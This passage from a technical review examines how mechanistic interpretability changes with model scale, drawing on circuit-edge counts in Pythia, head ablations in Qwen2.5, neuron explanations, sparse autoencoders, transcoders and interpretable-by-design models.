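In both pairs, the larger model needs more than twice as many edges to reach about the same error, which contradicts the fixed-error reading. These edges are a much smaller share of its total, which supports the proportional reading. The fixed-size reading also fails for at least one pair. In this table, Pythia-1.4B's circuit has more edges than Pythia-160M's but still has higher divergence. Cutting it to 1,396 edges would probably widen the gap, since keeping fewer edges normally increases the error.

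The rise in divergence is partly due to the chosen thresholds. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each model, from options that kept the divergence below 0.5, retained at least 80% of accuracy and fell within an expected range of sizes. The circuits for Pythia-1B and 1.4B lie just below the 0.5 limit. Pythia-410M and 1.4B start from graphs of the same size, but the threshold for Pythia-410M is 2.5 times as strict, which may be why its divergence is lower. A stricter threshold for Pythia-1.4B would have given a more faithful circuit with more edges.

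### The same threshold in every model

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report the number of edges in each model's graph at the next stricter and next looser thresholds. The thresholds overlap across models, which allows a comparison of all five at about 0.00063. The table lists the models by graph size.

| Model | Width | Edges in full graph | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 1,324 | 590 |
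| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 10,009 | 1,425 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 11,467 | 1,396 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 80,581 | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 80,581 | 2,097 |

The number of retained edges grows with the size of the graph (which depends on the number of layers and heads) but hardly depends on the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has about six times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, but its graph is similar in size and almost the same number of edges are retained. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which differ mainly in width, also have nearly equal numbers of retained edges.

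A second method, EAP-IG, gives the same pattern. It uses gradients to estimate how important each edge is, then ranks the edges. The researchers tested circuits of ten sizes, each made from the highest-ranked edges. The smallest circuit that reached at least half of the full model's accuracy had roughly 2,800 edges in Pythia-160M and 2,700 in Pythia-1B. It had roughly 10,700 in Pythia-410M and 11,400 in Pythia-1.4B. These numbers are approximate because the ten sizes are widely spaced.

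On this task, adding layers and heads increases the number of edges in the circuit, while adding width does not change it. But an edge in Pythia-1B can carry more information and take longer to describe than one in Pythia-160M, because each head works with vectors of 256 numbers instead of 64. The comparison also uses the same threshold for discarding an edge in every model, so the total error can differ between models. ACDC used fewer example prompts for the larger models, from 256 for the two smallest down to 64 for Pythia-1.4B.

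The results on a second task are less clear. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with the subject of a sentence when a nearer noun differed from it in number. At a shared threshold of about 0.0016, the circuits had 99 edges in Pythia-160M, 133 in Pythia-410M and 151 in Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B's circuit therefore had about 50% more edges than Pythia-160M's, even though Pythia-1B has a slightly smaller graph. The circuits had 30 edges in Pythia-70M and 386 in Pythia-1.4B, but the researchers used a looser threshold for the first and a stricter one for the second.

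### Several circuits for the same task

Larger models also have less clearly defined circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the copying experiment with new samples of words from the same set, 68–73% of the circuit edges in Pythia-70M appeared in all three circuits, compared with only 21–27% in Pythia-1.4B. Each circuit's accuracy on the others' test prompts was still 99–102% of its accuracy on its own.

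The edges common to all five word sets kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges shared by at least three sets closed nearly all of this gap in the four larger models. These results suggest that a larger model has more interchangeable routes for the same computation, and that small differences in the prompts determine which route the algorithm keeps. The researchers caution that some of the variation comes from the algorithm itself.

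Having several equally good circuits does little harm to someone who only wants to predict the model's output. It matters more for finding out which components perform the task, because a single extraction identifies them less reliably in a larger model.

The result also affects studies that count whole heads. Keeping a head in the circuit usually means keeping all of its outgoing edges, including those that the algorithm discarded. For the circuit made of edges common to all five word sets, keeping every outgoing edge of its heads raised accuracy by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. Comparing whole heads could therefore show circuits becoming more faithful with scale even when the selected edges become less faithful.

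A faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task of identifying which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit for the mixture from Llama 3.1 8B. This circuit included parts of the circuits for both tasks. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. The circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit from the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition.

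Rai and colleagues found similar differences within single tasks. They compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence, in the smallest GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In another 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. One circuit from Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in a list and 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

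These findings make circuit sizes harder to compare across models. If a larger model uses different mechanisms for different versions of a task, its circuit for the whole task will be larger even if the circuit for each version is small. Rai and colleagues tested seven pairs in every model on the indirect-object task. Both circuits transferred in none of the pairs for GPT-2, one for Llama and two for Qwen. These numbers are too small to establish a trend.

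### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention layers affects circuits more than the number of parameters does. He compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on identifying indirect objects, induction (completing a repeated sequence) and factual recall. For each task, he removes attention heads one at a time, roughly in order of importance, and counts how many removals it takes to cause 80% of the possible damage.

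| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The families clearly differ, but size has no consistent effect within them. On induction, the count rises from 22 to 28 in Pythia and from 2 to 6 in Qwen2.5. On factual recall, the count falls from 36 to 4 between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B with one set of facts, but rises from 50 to 93 with the other. Pythia-160M failed the induction task, but in experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues it copied the target correctly at least 92.9% of the time. Their prompts repeated five words before the target instead of one token, so even whether researchers find a copying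 circuit depends on how they test for it.

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to grouped-query attention. An attention head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The result determines how much of each token's value the head passes on. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, but in Qwen2.5 several query heads share one set, called a key-value head. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only 4 key-value heads, so removing one key-value head disables seven query heads at once, which could concentrate the damage.

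The same fact makes the counts hard to compare. Six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disable as many as 42 of its 784 query heads, or 5.4%. The 28 removals in Pythia-6.9B amount to 2.7% of its 1,024 heads. Measured in query heads, the Qwen2.5 circuit may be no smaller than the Pythia circuit. Part of the reported concentration may come from removing heads in groups.

The damage also may not be specific to the task. In each model, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important heads for indirect objects and for factual recall are in layer 0, the first layer, and share the same key-value head. These tasks have little in common, so that component may supply information that most later computation needs. If so, removing it would damage almost anything the model does, and a count of one would measure the model's fragility rather than the size of a circuit.

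As a control, Venkatesh removed randomly chosen heads from middle layers, and this caused no damage. This shows only that layer 0 matters more than those heads. A better test would measure the model's loss on unrelated text after removing the same key-value head. If the loss barely changed, the head would be specific to the two tasks.

Venkatesh also writes in one place that breaking factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B takes eight removals, but his results table and another sentence give the number as one. If one is correct, these counts don't support the abrupt change he describes between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which recall depends on a single bottleneck. A separate experiment does support some difference between the smallest Qwen2.5 model and the others. Removing all the heads in layer 0 cut accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by 97% and 93% in the other two.

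Even if the contrast between the families is real, it may have a cause other than grouped-query attention. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. His factual recall prompts also differed, with questions for Qwen2.5 and sentences to complete for Pythia. Only matched training runs could isolate the effect of grouped-query attention.

Li and Webb (2026) show in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that training data can determine which mechanisms form. They trained small networks to infer an abstract pattern, ABA or ABB, from an example made of arbitrary tokens. To check whether a network represented the pattern, they changed its internal state from one pattern to the other and counted how often its answer changed accordingly. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this happened 5% of the time after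 training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. It happened 100% of the time in a transformer forced to use identical projections for queries, keys and values. Li and Webb did not test grouped-query attention or count heads.

Venkatesh's measure also tests only whether heads are necessary. Counting removals doesn't show whether the removed heads could perform the task without the rest of the network, so it cannot establish that a small circuit describes Qwen2.5 accurately.

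### The objection to causal abstraction

Some researchers go beyond identifying components and claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. In the theory of causal abstraction, this means that the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

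A powerful map can make the test too easy to pass. Suppose a network takes three bits, a, b and c, and computes whether their sum is odd. One algorithm first computes whether a + b is odd and then adds c. Another starts with b + c and then adds a. If the network has a layer with a different activation vector for each of the eight inputs, a lookup table can map each vector to the intermediate result of either algorithm.

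To change the result for a + b, the map uses a lookup table to find the vector of an input that has the desired result and the same c, and puts that vector into the network. The output is then correct because the network handles all eight inputs correctly. The second algorithm passes the test in the same way, so passing does not show which of the two algorithms the network uses.

Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, because they assume that networks represent features as directions. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. They argue that without it, researchers have no principled way to trade the map's complexity against its accuracy. They conclude that causal abstraction needs an additional assumption about how networks encode information.

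No direct rebuttal of the proof appears to exist, but researchers can limit its practical consequences. For example, they can state openly that they assume a linear map and look for independent evidence that the assumption holds. They can also test the map on inputs not used to fit it. A plain lookup table would fail this test, but a sufficiently powerful map could still pass by learning to compute the variable itself. The objection applies less to the edge counts above, because the circuit's nodes are the model's own components and the researchers fit no map. It would apply if the researchers claimed that the components implement a specific algorithm.

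To test their method on networks with known mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used separate components for the two rules. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas in the main experiment, edges specific to one frequency band gave other bands 81–97% of the benefit they gave their own. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks designed to contain them.

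The objection also affects the one result in their study that favours the fixed-error reading. They used Boundless DAS, which learns a rotation of the residual stream and finds how many of the rotated dimensions carry a given piece of information. The information that distinguishes rare words from common ones took up 29 to 32 dimensions in Pythia-70M and only 12 to 14 in Pythia-1.4B, even though the larger model's residual stream is four times as wide. Both models had perfect accuracy on the method's own test.

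However, a rotation of 2,048 dimensions has about sixteen times as many parameters as a rotation of 512, so the map for the larger model had more freedom to pack the information into a few dimensions, even though both maps were linear. Fitting the same kind of rotation to untrained controls of both sizes would show how much of the decrease comes from this freedom. The measured information is also about how common the words are, not the copying computation that the circuits describe.

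## Evidence from neurons, features and replacement models

Even a small circuit explains little if its components are hard to describe, so researchers also study single neurons and features extracted from groups of neurons. The quality of the descriptions depends on the size of the network and on the size of the tool used to describe it, such as the language model that writes the explanations or the set of available features. A larger tool usually gives a better description, so comparing networks is misleading if the tool also changes.

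### People judging units in vision models

A unit in a vision model is a neuron or one output channel of a layer. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people can learn what a unit responds to by looking at images. They compared nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and picked 84 units at random from each.

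Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more, so guessing gives a score of 50%. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images optimised for the unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

With photographs, the models scored about 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million brought no clear benefit. These scores come from the easiest version of the task, where one of the two new images is among the most activating in the dataset and the other is among the least. Scores fell sharply when the images were less extreme.

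The nine models differ in architecture as well as size, and even the largest has fewer parameters than the smallest GPT-2. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used a control experiment to show that the task is also flawed. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could apparently find the right answer by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating ones.

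ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Against the new chance baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above and ViT-B/32 is 26 or 27 above, depending on rounding, so the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50 had less room for improvement, because its baseline is 40 points below a perfect score and ViT-B/32's is about 46 points below. Both models achieve about 57% of the possible improvement over their baselines. Their ranking therefore depends on the correction, but the finding that they barely differ still holds.

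### An automated score for 835 vision models

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look to people. The program checks which of the two new images looks more like the strongly activating references and less like the weakly activating ones, and converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly. Its scores for individual units correlated with human scores at 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows.

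The average scores of 835 models ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. This is evidence about capability, which is related to size but distinct from it. The same pattern appeared during the training of one ResNet-50. Its score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then fell as accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, better performance can make units harder to interpret even when the network's size stays the same.

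Width had the opposite association, with more interpretable units in convolutional and linear layers that were wide relative to the rest of their model (correlation 0.94). But this correlation is across only five groups of layers, and other properties such as depth may vary with width. The program also uses the weakly activating images, so it could benefit from the same shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in people.

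### Written explanations of neurons in GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2-XL. GPT-4 received texts on which a neuron activated strongly, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation. A simulator model then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

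*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15 across GPT-2-XL's 307,200 neurons, with only about 1,000 above 0.8. A correlation of 0.15 means the best linear fit to the predictions accounts for about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations.

Bills and colleagues also varied the sizes of the explainer, the simulator and the studied model separately, which separates the effect of the tools from that of the studied network. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), larger explainers wrote slightly better explanations and larger simulators made better predictions, but scores fell steeply as the studied model grew. Because the explanations stay short at every model size, this test comes close to the fixed-size comparison, and its result counts against the hypothesis for the average neuron.

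Depth may be part of the reason, since neurons in later layers of GPT-2-XL had lower scores. If scores fall with a layer's number rather than its relative position, a model with more layers will have a lower average even if its early layers are as easy to explain as a small model's. GPT-4's limits as an explainer also contribute, since OpenAI reports that its explanations were still worse than those written by people.

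Single neurons may also be the wrong parts to describe. Bills and colleagues searched for weighted combinations of neurons, called directions, that were easier to explain. They alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation's predictions. In one layer, the directions they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. Part of this gain is expected because the search maximised the score itself. Still, the same layer can seem hard or fairly easy to explain depending on which directions someone chooses.

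### Neurons that recur across models

An average over all neurons can hide a group that behaves differently. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied what they call Rosetta neurons, which appear in several independently trained models. To find them, they ran two language models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match.

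They compared models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. If x is the average number of neurons in the two models, the number of matches R followed

R = c xᵃ

with a between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models had from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold range. Over this range, the formula implies that the number of recurring neurons grows by a factor of 7 to 15, while their share of all neurons falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Untrained controls produced very few matches and no consistent trend with size, so the larger number of candidates does not explain the growth.

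Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in language models by comparing the vector a neuron writes to the residual stream with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. A selective neuron aligns strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. They summarised these alignments with excess kurtosis, a statistic that is zero for a bell curve and large when a few values lie far from the others. In Pythia, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for recurring neurons, while for other neurons it fell and stayed near zero.

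Unlike many measures in the earlier sections, excess kurtosis hardly depends on width. For random vectors of width m, it is −6/(m + 2), which is −0.01 at width 512 and −0.001 at 4,096. Greater width alone therefore cannot explain a substantial rise. The average could still depend heavily on a few extreme neurons, because kurtosis has no practical upper limit.

Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron in a vision model and asked whether the neuron responded to one coherent visual feature. As the models grew, the proportion of neurons with a single clear feature rose among recurring neurons and fell among the others.

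These findings are compatible with the falling scores that Bills and colleagues found, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring neurons | 200 | 800 |
| Share of these that are clear | 50% | 80% |
| Other neurons | 800 | 9,200 |
| Share of these that are clear | 20% | 10% |
| All clear neurons | 260 | 1,560 |
| Share of all neurons that are clear | 26% | 16% |

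The large model has six times as many clear neurons as the small one, and its recurring neurons are clearer, but a smaller share of its neurons are clear overall.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The feature of rank r has importance r⁻ᵝ, with β above 1. Its isolation score s measures how far one neuron responds to this feature instead of to a mixture. Isolating a feature has diminishing returns, so its benefit is its importance times log(1 + s), and the total isolation available is proportional to the number of neurons N. The best allocation gives every isolated feature the same marginal benefit, which leads to

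s = (r₀/r)ᵝ − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and s = 0 for the rest. With β = 2, the cutoff works out as r₀ = 1 + √B, where B is the isolation budget. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in neurons, which raises B from 100 to 10,000.

| | B = 100 | B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank | 11 | 101 |
| Isolation of feature 5 | 3.8 | 407 |
| Isolation of feature 50 | 0 | 3.1 |
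| Isolation of feature 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Features with a score of at least 3 | 5 | 50 |

Features that were already isolated become much cleaner, some new ones emerge, and a long tail remains mixed. When the number of neurons grows a hundredfold, the number of features above the threshold grows only tenfold. The model is idealised, and Dravid and colleagues have not derived this allocation from how networks train.

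The recurring neurons were also more specialised in larger Pythia models, where the texts that activated them most were more often code or mathematics and less often general prose or conversation. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded so specifically to JavaScript that the researchers could use it to select JavaScript functions from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means a perfect selection. A neuron outside the recurring group that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

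Such specialised neurons fit the earlier suggestion that rare features lengthen a full description of a network but leave most local descriptions unaffected. However, the less selective neurons are a growing majority, and they may perform much of the computation on a typical input. Whether local description gets easier depends on how much of the computation passes through each group, which selectivity does not measure.

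All the Pythia models saw the same data for the same number of tokens, so longer training cannot explain the trend in that family. This control is necessary because training length also affects internal structure. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained small transformers to predict a sequence from a process with three hidden states. As training continued, a linear map from the network's last layer recovered the ideal estimate of the hidden state with decreasing error. In a run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts varied only the number of training steps, and he calls the effect of scale on internal structure under-explored.

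### Sparse autoencoders and their error

Researchers now often describe a network with features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of feature directions, its dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. For an activation vector x,

f = TopK(Ex)

x̂ = Df

where E and D are learned matrices and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. (Most versions also add constant terms.) Training reduces the squared distance between x and the reconstruction x̂. To compare different models, researchers can divide this error by the error from always predicting the average activation.

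Suppose x is (3, 3), the average activation is zero and the dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With k = 1, the best reconstruction is (3, 0) or (0, 3), and the relative error is 9/18, or 50%. Adding a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), allows the reconstruction (2.52, 3.36) and reduces the error to 2%. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the error even if k stays the same. With k = 2, the first two directions reconstruct x exactly, but any two independent directions would do the same, so the exact reconstruction explains nothing.

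*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured both effects for GPT-4. With n features in the dictionary, the error followed

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second is a floor that depends only on k. The formula gives these errors:

| Dictionary size | k = 32 | k = 128 |
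|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Using four times as many active features reduces the error more than making the dictionary sixteen times as large. An autoencoder's fidelity is therefore weak evidence about the studied model unless both the number of active features and the dictionary size are known.

The paper also varied the size of the studied model. With k held constant, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as features were added. For GPT-4 at k = 32, the part of the error above the floor falls as the number of features to the power −0.16, so halving it takes about 71 times as many features. For a hypothetical model with an exponent of −0.10, halving it would take about 1,000 times as many.

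At a fixed dictionary size and a fixed k, the larger model has a higher error, which contradicts the fixed-size reading of "more accurate". Under the fixed-error reading, the answer depends on whether the description is local or global. The local description, near one input, consists of the k active features and their values. The global description includes the whole dictionary, which has to cover all inputs. If a larger dictionary allows the same error with the same k, the global description grows while the local one stays almost the same length, because picking one feature out of 16 million takes 24 bits, only four more than picking one out of a million.

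That resembles the second half of the hypothesis, that local descriptions stay short while the whole network becomes more complex. But it doesn't support the claim that local descriptions become more accurate. A sparse autoencoder also differs from the GPT-2 surrogate in that it describes the state at one layer, while the surrogate predicts how the network responds to a perturbation.

Reconstruction error can also be a poor measure of how much a mistake affects the network's output. If later layers amplify one direction by 10 and another by 1, an error of 0.1 along the first has the same effect as an error of 1 along the second, even though its squared error is a hundred times smaller. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the network with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and measuring how much the output changes.

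### Whether people understand the features

A low reconstruction error does not mean that people can understand the features. In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues tested whether people could understand sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Participants saw images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image, and the researchers scored these clicks for localizability on a scale where chance is 50. Other participants described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the images and each other.

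Of the six transformers, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four are about as large as ViT-B but were trained in different ways, for example by matching images to captions.

| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | Four other models of ViT-B's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86 | 71–79.7 |
| Fit between descriptions and images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.253–0.266 |
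| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433–0.458 |

ViT-B, the larger of the two supervised models, did better than ViT-S on localizability and agreement and about equally well on fit. This mildly supports a benefit of scale, but it comes from a single pair of models. The comparison also mixes two ways of sizing the autoencoders. Both had 38 active features per image patch, but their dictionaries grew in proportion to model width, from 3,840 features for ViT-S to 7,680 for ViT-B.

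Training made a larger difference than size. Localizability rose by about 6 points from ViT-S to ViT-B, but it was up to 15 points lower in the other models of ViT-B's size. One of them, DINOv3, was trained with an objective that encourages local features, and it scored almost 9 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2. Someone comparing sizes across model families could easily mistake such differences for an effect of scale.

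### Replacement models

Transcoders extend the same approach from states to computation, because they imitate what an MLP does instead of rebuilding a single activation vector. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If fₖ lists the active features that read from layer k, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer n is

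ŷₙ = D₁ₙf₁ + D₂ₙf₂ + … + Dₙₙfₙ

where each D is a learned matrix. A feature can thus affect several layers directly, so researchers don't need a separate copy of it at every layer when they trace a computation.

The local replacement model adds an error term to each layer:

eₙ = yₙ − ŷₙ

Here yₙ is the true MLP output on one prompt, and eₙ stays fixed at its value for that prompt. In the two-number layer from the earlier sections, the nonlinear part outputs (1, 0.5) at the input (1, 2). If a transcoder gives (0.9, 0.6), adding the error term (0.1, −0.1) restores the correct output. The squared length of this error term is 1.6% of the output's squared length. A useless transcoder that always returned (0, 0) would also match after correction, but its error term would be (1, 0.5), or 100% of the output. A meaningful test of fidelity therefore has to measure something else, such as the size of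 the error terms or the response to a push.

The fidelity figures given earlier for Ameisen and colleagues' work describe a single 18-layer model, so they cannot reveal a trend with size.

Comparing two sizes fairly is harder with cross-layer transcoders than with sparse autoencoders, because the transcoder grows with the network even when the number of features per layer stays the same. Each feature needs a set of output weights for its own layer and every later one, so one feature per layer requires 78 sets in a 12-layer model and 666 in a 36-layer model. GPT-2-large is also wider than the smallest GPT-2, so its transcoder would have about 14 times as many output weights, although the model has only about 6 times as many parameters.

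Fixed attention patterns also make the comparison harder. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and GPT-2-large has 720, so a local replacement model of GPT-2-large copies five times as many patterns from the original. If its predictions were more accurate, some of the improvement could come from the extra patterns. A useful comparison would report the number of features, the number active on each token and the size of the error terms. It would also test how both networks respond when their attention patterns are free to change.

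### Networks trained to be interpretable

In all the work above, researchers trained a network for performance and then tried to describe it. A network's design can make it easier to describe at a given size. For example, OpenAI reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of its neuron explanations.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) made interpretability part of training. Their main model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. A module between the transformer's last layer and its output scores represents the text through a list of concepts. They built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

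The module computes the score of each possible token by adding contributions from named concepts, a part for information that the list of concepts misses, and a remainder. For example, a score of 5 could be the sum of 3 from the concepts, 1.5 from the second part, and 0.5 from the remainder. The contributions add up exactly to the score, and changing a concept's contribution strengthens or weakens that concept.

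Madsen and colleagues trained both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. Four measures of interpretability improved with compute in both types of model:

- how accurately the model predicts which concepts apply to a text
- how cleanly it separates the named concepts from the unnamed information
- how much of its prediction passes through concepts instead of the remainder
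- how closely the vectors for the concepts match their human-readable labels

They conclude that such models become easier to understand with scale. The loss in performance also did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

These results show that scale and interpretability can increase together, at least by these measures. But the model is trained to predict the concept labels, so concept prediction improves in larger runs partly because larger models usually do better at their training task. An ordinary language model has no concept labels to learn and no concept module that its predictions must pass through. The trend also does not isolate the effect of size, because compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training.

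The decomposition also covers only the last step, in which the concepts combine to produce an output. It does not explain how the preceding layers recognised those concepts. Those layers form an ordinary transformer, and its depth dynamics could become more or less regular with scale without changing the sum at the end. The four measures therefore do not test the regularity that Nettasinghe and Joseph reported in GPT-2.

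Weight-sparse training simplifies the layers themselves by keeping most of the weights at exactly zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Barez and colleagues include it in their survey of models that are interpretable by design, and OpenAI presented transformers trained this way in 2025. If each unit takes input from 10 others, tracing a result back two steps leads to at most 100 units. In a dense network of width 1,000, tracing it back just one step can involve all 1,000 units in the preceding layer.

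A weight-sparse network has a short description partly because training forces most of its weights to be zero. This does not show that an ordinary network of the same size performs the task in the same way, because training without the restriction can produce a solution that spreads the computation over many weights. Researchers could train a sparse network to imitate an ordinary network's internal computation, but it would then be a replacement model, and they would again have to measure how closely it matches the original at each size.

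## Local accuracy, global complexity and opacity

The evidence so far mostly concerns the first half of the hypothesis, local accuracy. The second half is that a larger network takes longer to describe as a whole. This can seem too obvious to need evidence, and Nettasinghe and Joseph assume it for GPT-2. Singh infers something similar from the thousands of attention heads in a large model.

A network's architecture and weights describe it completely, so the number of weights sets only an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. That limit is 774 million numbers for GPT-2-large and 124 million for the smallest GPT-2. Either model's shortest description could be far below its limit, and the larger model's need not be longer.

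A larger network can do more than a smaller one and still be simpler to describe. Suppose a small network has memorised the answers to a random half of the 10,000 addition problems that use two numbers from 0 to 99. A full description has to list which 5,000 problems it can solve. If a larger network has learned to carry digits, it can solve all 10,000, and a few lines of code describe how. Whether global complexity grows with scale is therefore an empirical question.

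It is also hard to answer directly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that reproduces a given behaviour. Researchers have to rely on substitutes. They could count the tasks a network has learned or the distinct mechanisms it uses, measure how much its Jacobians vary between inputs, or look for the shortest description they can find.

### Tasks that only larger models learn

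Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that larger models do more kinds of things. They start from a formula that researchers often fit to the loss of language models:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting text), N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. With unlimited data the last term disappears but the term with N remains, so more data cannot remove the extra loss that comes from a model being small.

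The exponents they quote, 0.46 for α and 0.51 for β, allow a rough estimate of when this matters. If computation is proportional to N × D, a model trained with the best split of a fixed compute budget has an avoidable loss of (1 + α/β) × A/Nᵅ, which is 1.9 times what the same model would reach with unlimited data. A small model with unlimited data can therefore match a model up to about four times its size that was trained on the best amount of data for its compute budget. This estimate extrapolates a fitted curve, and Huang and colleagues warn that the curve may not hold for unlimited data.

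A larger model may have a lower loss only because it does the same tasks better. To find out which parts of the data small models miss, Huang and colleagues trained toy networks on mixtures of 32 tasks, the rarest of which could make up as little as 0.25% of the examples. Wider networks did better mainly on the rare tasks.

Their explanation is that common tasks change the weights only to the extent that the network has not yet learned them. A wide network soon learns the common tasks almost completely, so their updates become weak and leave the features of rare tasks intact. A narrow network has not fully learned the common tasks, and their updates overwrite what it has just learned about a rare one. To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps, such as 1,280, and then added its examples in one batch, which kept the overall frequency the same. Narrow networks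 learned part of the task from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks retained what they had learned and improved with later batches.

In the OLMo experiment, too, only the larger models learned the added tasks that were both infrequent and complex.

This is good evidence that larger models have a wider range of behaviour, but weaker evidence that they need longer descriptions. In the toy data, every task needs its own features by design, so learning more tasks always lengthens the description, but tasks in real text can share grammar, facts and methods. However, the larger OLMo models represented more features of the new tasks, which suggests that at least some of the extra behaviour needed extra parts.

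### Mechanisms and Jacobians

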